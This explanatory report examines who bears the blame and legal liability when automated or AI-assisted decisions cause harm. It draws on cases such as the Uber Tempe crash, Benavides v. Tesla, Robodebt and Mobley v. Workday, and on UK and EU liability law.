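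The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software to brake at full force only when that could prevent a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. In an idealised calculation, immediate braking at the strongest level Uber allowed would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph.

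Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo's simulations suggested the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez, the operator, did have some control. Video showed Vasquez looking down towards a phone, then up at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

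Uber could have foreseen its operator's distraction. The NTSB calls it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had tools for checking on its operators but did not use them properly. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

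Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the operator, Vasquez. A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a 2019 letter quoted in KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family. None of Uber's officials faced charges, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

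Vasquez probably deserved some of the blame, because she had both the time and the controls to act. But the people who chose the one-second delay and removed the second operator also raised the risk, and the criminal courts never examined their decisions. The NTSB's findings couldn't easily make up for this, because American law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

### Benavides v. Tesla

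A Florida jury divided the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode Autopilot's speed limit. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

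McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up. He admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at the speed the car was traveling. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

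Tesla also had options for limiting McGee's misuse of Autopilot. It told owners in the manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee turn it on along a two-lane county road. Autopilot shut off when a driver ignored repeated warnings, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and could restore Autopilot by shifting the car into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

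Tesla had also run an advertisement that said, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." This is an unusually direct description of a moral crumple zone, though there is no evidence that McGee saw the advertisement.

Tesla usually blamed the driver in Autopilot lawsuits, and this had worked before, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This time the people suing were bystanders. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

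The jury also saw crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers it did not have. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how a hacker working for the lawyers recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, but made the company pay for retrieving it.

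The data helped both sides because it showed that the car detected the SUV, but only from about 170 feet away, when an alert would have given McGee less than two seconds to react. The missing alert is therefore a fairly weak argument against Tesla. The stronger argument concerns the company's decisions, made long before the crash, about where Autopilot would work and how easily an inattentive driver could turn it back on.

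The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

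The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving, and that companies will stop offering safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. The argument is somewhat convincing for automatic braking, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake unnecessarily and cause a collision. It is less convincing for limiting where Autopilot works, because Tesla had already stated in its manual where drivers should use it.

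### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000. Averaging would not create this error for someone with steady earnings, but many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, as the royal commission's expert explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

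At first, the recipients took the blame. They had to disprove debts that were sometimes years old. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, said the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. The social services department warned in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility. But the royal commission found that the proposal later sent to cabinet was misleading.

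The commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Someone who phoned the student's employer could have found out when the job ended. But adding a person to approve each debt would not have helped if that person had to follow the policy of averaging, because even a conscientious reviewer would then have confirmed the false debt.

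Members of an appeals tribunal outside the department struck down income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision helped one person but left the policy in place. The government abandoned averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

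Taxpayers have paid most of the cost. The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could penalise only those still employed in the service.

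### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human reviewers were involved throughout when the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The authority ordered many of them to repay all the childcare benefits they had received, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications by risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials did not know why the model had given an application a high score. They could ask a parent for more documents, but could not tell whether citizenship had raised the score.

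The algorithm caused only part of the scandal. Some wrongful accusations came before it, and officials and ministers had chosen to reclaim a full year's benefit after small mistakes. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. A better-informed reviewer might have cleared some parents but would still have had to apply the harsh rule to the rest.

Journalists, two members of parliament and the parents' lawyers uncovered the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. This resembles the pattern Thompson complained about, in which leaders who take responsibility rarely suffer much for it.

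Prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The fine came from public money, so taxpayers paid it, including the parents the tax authority had wronged.

### Health insurers' denials

American health insurers often promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare tests and procedures with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

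That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that reviewers could sign off on 50 denials in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool to speed up payment, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But a patient whose claim Cigna rejected could still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action against the company to continue.

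A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns an algorithm called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company stopped paying for care patients were still receiving once the estimated time had passed, even if the patients' own doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

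The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's predictions. If so, staff could override the algorithm, but doing so often would make them miss their targets.

The plaintiffs also allege a 90 per cent error rate, because patients won about nine in ten of their appeals. The appeals don't establish that rate, because very few patients appealed, and those who did probably had stronger cases than the rest. They do suggest that many other patients could have won if they had appealed.

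In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken its contract. Its policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A promise of human review can easily serve as cover for automation, but in this case it gave the patients a basis for their contract claim. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

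### The strike on a school in Minab

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The United States was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can yet say who or what was responsible. Civil laws such as the EU's AI Act do not cover military systems.

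### How the causes came to light

In the civil cases, the person closest to the system rarely exposed what had gone wrong further up the decision chain.

| Case | What the nearest person could do | Who bore the consequences | What exposed the wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Watch the road and brake | The operator got probation and Uber settled | A federal accident investigation |
| Tesla | Watch the road and brake | The driver settled, and Tesla is appealing against the damages | Court disclosure and recovered crash data |
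| Robodebt | Very little, as the scheme removed most human checks | Recipients first, then taxpayers | Lawsuits and a royal commission |
| Dutch benefits | Review a case without knowing why the model had flagged it | Parents first, then the government and taxpayers | Journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Insurance denials | Override in theory, with little time or freedom to do so | Patients, while the lawsuits continue | Leaked documents, former staff and lawsuits |

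Elish's conditions help explain why the two kinds of case turned out so differently. A car crash has a date, a victim, usually a video, and one obvious person to blame. Each false debt or denied claim looks like a private dispute, and the people affected can take years to find out that thousands of others had the same problem, by which time the person who handled any one case hardly matters.

At Cigna, a doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgment, which made the cause harder to see. In Tempe, the operator's obvious failure gave the police and prosecutors a simpler explanation than Uber's design decisions. The Australian tribunal members were the reviewers most clearly on the side of the people affected. They did not work for the department and could reject its method.

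Unlike overseers, inquiries and courts could demand documents and question senior people under oath. But the royal commission didn't report until almost four years after Robodebt ended, and the Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a human more than a machine for a shared failure. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, and on the human when both had. The jury in the Tesla case likewise put more of the fault on the driver, McGee, although it also heard that he had been speeding and looking for his phone.

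In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

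| What the AI did | Found against the radiologist, brain bleed | Found against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| Found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist missed the same problem in every version. Participants were not statistically significantly less likely to find against the radiologist when an AI had also missed the problem than when no AI was used, but they were considerably more likely to do so when the radiologist had overruled an AI that found it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist. This is sensible, because ignoring an alarm that is usually false is weaker evidence of carelessness.

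The participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Even so, a radiologist worried about a lawsuit may reasonably expect an ignored warning to look bad in court.

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and five of those patients have a brain bleed. If the radiologist overrides every warning, they will be right 95 times, but five patients could have a strong case against them. If they follow every warning, 95 patients will get an unnecessary further test, but few of them will sue. Following the AI is therefore legally safer for the radiologist, even when their own judgment is good. It may also be better for patients when the danger is a brain bleed, which can be fatal if missed, but it may not be when the AI flags a slow-growing lump and the further test is a risky biopsy.

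An earlier experiment complicates this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice were less likely to be judged harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce harsh judgments. Doctors did not benefit from rejecting the AI's advice in either case.

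The recruiter in the hiring example has a similar incentive, without any risk of a lawsuit. If the recruiter interviews the applicant who scored 34, and the chain hires that applicant, who then performs badly, a manager can look up the score and ask why the recruiter ignored it. If the recruiter confirms the rejection, nobody at the chain is likely to ask about it.

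## Who is liable when an AI-assisted decision causes harm?

A radiologist who loses a negligence case rarely pays the damages personally. The hospital or its insurer usually pays, and may then try to recover some of the money from the company that made the AI.

Courts have decided very few cases about AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how that law applies to harm nobody intended. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, which published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but it may well influence them.

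The table shows how the five main routes to compensation apply to two people. One is a patient whose tumour was missed by both a hospital's AI tool and the doctor who checked its result. The other is the job applicant who scored 34.

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant has to prove | Effect of a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's negligence | The doctor, in theory | The doctor was careless and this caused the harm | Helps the claimant, who needs a careless person |
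| Employer's liability for staff | The hospital | A member of staff was negligent at work | Helps, for the same reason |
| Deployer's own negligence | The hospital | It chose, tested or organised the use of the tool carelessly | Helps or hurts, depending on whether the reviewer could do the job |
| Product liability | The provider | A defect in the tool caused the harm | Usually makes little difference |
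| Discrimination law | The employer, and perhaps the provider | The tool put a protected group at a disadvantage | Seldom defeats the claim |

### When a doctor misses what the AI missed

Courts judge doctors by the standards of competent members of their profession. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UKJT's view that, by this standard, a doctor may be negligent for using an unsuitable AI model, not looking into a tool before relying on it, or not checking its outputs effectively. The UKJT thinks a doctor may also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

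If the doctor was careless, the patient can claim from the hospital under vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. The patient doesn't have to prove that the hospital itself did anything wrong. But an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its mistakes. If the hospital let the tool clear scans alone and it missed a tumour, the patient could not claim on this basis.

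A patient whose scan no doctor had checked could still rely on a non-delegable duty, which the hospital cannot pass to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT thinks a hospital with such a duty would probably be liable for the harm even if it had not been negligent in allowing the use of AI. The hospital could not escape that liability by blaming the provider. The supermarket chain owes its employees a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, but it almost certainly owes job applicants no similar duty. The applicant would also struggle to win a claim based on the recruiter's carelessness, because courts rarely recognise a duty of care over lost wages alone.

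A hospital can also be negligent in how it chose the tool, tested it or organised the work around it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists human oversight among the practical safeguards for organisations, along with record-keeping and due diligence. Giving doctors the original scan and enough time to study it is good evidence that the hospital took care. Because the hospital sets the workload, allowing them only ten seconds for each scan is evidence against it.

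In the earlier example, the patient couldn't show that either the provider's poor training data or the hospital's workload had, on its own, probably caused the missed tumour. But when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, English courts sometimes ask only whether each one "materially contributed" to it, and the UKJT, in its final statement, sees no reason in principle not to do this with AI. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) adds the condition that the harm would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined conduct. The two breaches together accounted for more than half of the missed tumours, so the patient could probably meet that condition. The patient would also have to convince the court that both organisations contributed to this particular missed tumour, when perhaps only one did.

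### Does the doctor's check protect the provider?

The provider might argue that the doctor's decision, not its software, caused the harm. Manufacturers made similar arguments long before AI. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of modern British negligence law, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle whose dark glass hid a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if there is no reasonable possibility that someone will examine the product before it reaches them.

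A provider whose tool's output is checked by a doctor has a better argument against liability than the ginger beer maker in Donoghue v Stevenson, unless doctors can't detect the tool's errors. Even when the doctor could have caught the error, a careless check will often not break the causal link between the provider and the harm, because the provider could have foreseen the carelessness. After decades of research on automation bias, a provider can hardly claim that it didn't expect doctors to follow its tool. It would have a stronger defence if the doctor knew the tool was broken and relied on it anyway.

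An AI's unpredictability is a weak defence. Deka Chambers reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually don't break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how closely people supervised the system, or should have supervised it.

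Companies further from the decision are harder to hold liable. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, but that the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable uses. If the scanning tool runs on a general-purpose model, the patient has a better claim against the company that turned the model into a scanning tool than against the model's developer.

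When a doctor and a provider have both caused the same injury, an English court can generally order either of them to pay the patient in full and leave them to divide the cost. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla owed compensation only for its 33 per cent share of the fault. A claimant who can recover only a share from each defendant won't be fully compensated if one of them can't pay.

The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce the patient's award, because English law reduces damages only for the claimant's own fault. But when a deployer is the claimant, its own poor oversight can count as fault. The UKJT's examples of such fault include a user who fails to step in when errors first appear. If the supermarket chain sued the software company over money the chain had lost, its recruiters' careless reviews could reduce the damages.

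### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product even if it took reasonable care, so the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies this rule to physical goods, and the UKJT thinks pure software is unlikely to count. A patient could use the Act if the faulty AI came inside a scanner, but probably not if the hospital had downloaded it. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, intends to review the Act.

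The EU has dropped this distinction. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, however the user gets access to it. It exempts free and open-source software that is not part of a commercial activity. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims, partly because claimants will also be able to recover for psychological harm.

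Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes this easier. Once a patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its training and test records, while protecting trade secrets. This power applies to the defendant in a product claim, and a hospital that merely uses a tool is not normally liable under the directive, so the power doesn't in itself give the patient access to the hospital's workload figures.

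Courts must also make certain presumptions, which the provider can rebut. They presume that the product was defective if:

- the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.

If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. In technically complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

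Suppose the patient with the missed tumour shows that poor training data made the tool defective. Defective scanning tools typically cause missed tumours, so the court presumes that the defect caused this one. The provider could then respond with its own statistics showing that most of these tumours would have been missed even with good data. The presumption requires the provider to argue against causation, but it doesn't guarantee that the patient will win.

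Article 14 of the AI Act could eventually help patients harmed by AI-assisted decisions. If courts treat it as a mandatory safety requirement, they could presume a tool is defective if its design prevents doctors from overseeing it properly. For AI in medical devices, Article 14 will not apply until August 2028.

A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce the provider's liability to the patient, because the directive rules out such reductions for the acts of third parties in general. The provider may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The doctor's role may still affect whether the tool was defective at all, since courts consider how the provider presented it and how people would foreseeably use it. A provider that sold the tool as a second opinion will argue that nobody was entitled to expect it to find every tumour. It is also unclear whether a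 tool that performs as well as advertised is defective each time it misses one.

The directive does almost nothing for the applicant who scored 34. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not in themselves give rise to liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed after a rejection might have a claim, but would have to show that a defect in the tool caused the illness.

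Some member states will probably miss the deadline. By June 2026, only about a third of the 27 had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claimants in states that miss the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on the old national rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that the new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. They won't cover the older tools that hospitals will be using for years.

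### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims that product liability doesn't cover. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any harm that national law compensates, including discrimination in recruitment. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it had. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

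Some of the duties concerned oversight. This presumption could have applied to a provider that had not designed a high-risk system for effective human oversight, or to a deployer that ignored the instructions for use.

However, a human reviewer's involvement could have put the case outside the proposal. Its preamble excluded harm from a human assessment in which the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the grounds that such harm is easy enough to trace to a person. An applicant rejected automatically would have benefited from the presumption, but a company could have argued that the applicant who scored 34 did not need it because a recruiter had made the decision. The experiments on biased recommendations suggest that this reasoning was too optimistic, since a recruiter may not know how much a score influenced the decision.

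The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Bauer reports that the proposal had no successor as of September 2026, so fault-based claims over AI still depend on national rules of proof.

### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law is therefore the rejected applicant's best route. The applicant usually doesn't have to prove carelessness or bad intentions. An employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, unless it can justify the practice. American lawyers call this disparate impact. Caring for a parent is not a protected characteristic in most laws, but if the applicants with career gaps are mostly women, marking applicants down for gaps could be sex discrimination.

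A recruiter's review seldom cures a biased AI recommendation. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) cites the US Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Connecticut v. Teal*, which held that a discriminatory step in a selection process can be unlawful even if the final results are balanced. In a 2011 case, the Court held that a manager's own judgment doesn't necessarily break the causal link to a biased colleague's earlier act. Chang argues that a biased recommendation should be treated similarly.

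The central question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a job applicant can sue the software company as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American employment discrimination statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and he argued that Workday was one.

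In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this argument go ahead, although she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. On the facts alleged, Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin said that the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40, by contrast, would not be an agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed a nationwide group action on age discrimination. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

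Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal on the point. In June, ruling on another motion to dismiss, she let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use employment gaps as a sign of illness, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. The hiring tool in this example also penalises gaps, so it could expose the chain to similar claims from people who had been ill.

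Lin's June ruling may also let applicants outside California use the state's law against a California software company, even when the employer is outside the state too. The American Society of Employers' *Update on the Mobley AI Applicant Class Action Case Against Workday* says this may be a stretch and that an appeals court could overturn it. None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

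Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even if the employer can't see or direct how its software scores people. An agent normally works under someone's control, but Chang says the legal test is whether the employer has the right to control the agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can reconfigure the software, audit it, override its results or end the contract. Chang also notes that regulations California adopted in 2025 define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions, even through an automated system.

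The agency theory is harder to apply when a recruiter makes the final decision. Chang considers the software company an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one piece of information among several. Applicants could support their claim with advertisements promising to cut recruiters' screening time. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose product recommends candidates to recruiters, under laws on credit and background reports rather than the agency theory. Chang treats this as a sign that the theory is less suited to tools that only recommend.

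Under this test, the software company is easier to hold liable when its customers' staff rubber-stamp the tool's output. Its liability then depends on how carefully those staff work. The company can't control that, but it can design a screen that encourages proper reading and stop selling the tool as a way to avoid reading.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can less easily dispute its role when it uses its own software to give information to the public. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

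Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this in February 2024. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

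Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, but the UKJT reaches a similar conclusion for England. Whittaker reports that a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Courts usually don't award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. Moffatt recovered his because he had relied on a statement made to him, whereas the applicant who scored 34 had no such statement to rely on.

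Human review can create liability for what an AI writes. The UKJT thinks a company is more likely to count as a publisher in defamation law if someone checked the AI's text before it went out. But skipping the check is also risky, because several common defences are unavailable for statements an AI wrote without human review.

### How contracts move the loss

A contract between the chain and the software company can decide which of them ultimately bears the cost of a claim, but it can't take away an applicant's right to sue the chain. The software company might agree to indemnify the chain, meaning it would reimburse the chain for claims over the tool. Or it might cap what it owes, exclude some kinds of loss, or require the chain to indemnify it. In *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), Clyde & Co expects terms on training data, testing, human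 oversight and third-party claims to become more important, because many companies may have influenced a single output.

Suppose the chain pays £200,000 to women whom the tool treated unfairly, and the contract limits the software company's liability to a year's fees, £30,000. The chain bears £170,000 even if the tool caused all the unfairness. If the contract also required a person to review every rejection properly, the software company might use that safeguard for applicants as a reason to pay nothing, since the chain's own logs would show recruiters confirming 120 rejections an hour.

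Without an indemnity, a British hospital can ask a court to make the provider contribute to the compensation under a 1978 statute, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains. The provider must also be liable to the patient for the same harm. Similar rules would give employers a reason to hope that claims like Mobley's succeed, because they could seek a contribution from a software company only if it was also liable to the applicants.

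Chang sees no problem in companies dividing the risk by contract, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than 10,000 customers. That is reasonable when both sides can bargain, but a town council or small clinic may have to accept the provider's standard terms. Under English law a court can refuse to enforce some unreasonable exclusions, but the customer first has to pay for a lawsuit.

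### The Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to use this bargaining power to pass liability to deployers. Deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to find risks or prevent harm. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

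In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper says that American insurers were asking to exclude AI risks they couldn't quantify. She warns that providers could pass uninsured losses to public bodies, and so to taxpayers. Ellen Lefley, of the legal charity JUSTICE, compares AI to knives. British law already divides duties along the supply chain for knives by banning the manufacture of some, restricting who may buy others and punishing people who misuse them.

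The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main remedy is a dedicated AI Bill. According to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), everyone who designs, develops or deploys an AI system would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. A single independent regulator could set codes of practice and penalise companies, and high-risk systems would need approval before use. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee sees the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties.

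In the supermarket chain's case, this would give the software company its own legal duty to investigate how the tool treats career gaps, whatever the contract said about who pays. The duty would not automatically entitle the applicant to compensation, which would depend on the wording of the Bill.

The committee and the UKJT were largely answering different questions, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The UKJT, which concluded that English law can already deal with AI harms, asked whether judges could apply existing private law. It left out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. The committee, whose examples include prisoner profiling and facial recognition, was concerned with whether people would get a remedy in practice. Even where the law is adequate, a rejected applicant may not be able to afford to use it.

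The government owed the committee a reply by 14 November. None had appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners urged the prime minister to act. On 18 November another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists inadequate liability and redress as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

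### Should providers be liable without fault?

Lawmakers could go further and make providers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm from their systems even if they were careful. The main argument for this is that it gives providers a reason to prevent more harm. Suppose £300,000 of better testing would prevent 20 missed tumours, each causing £50,000 of harm, or £1 million in total. If only a fifth of patients can prove carelessness, the provider expects testing to save it just £200,000 in damages, so it is cheaper not to test. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate all 20 patients, so it would do the testing.

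Making fault easier to prove could have the same effect. In this example, the provider would pay for the testing once more than 30 per cent of patients could win. Mozilla (2025), which makes the Firefox browser, favours this approach. It would have companies along the chain share liability if they were at fault, and would have the law ease the burden of proof and access to evidence.

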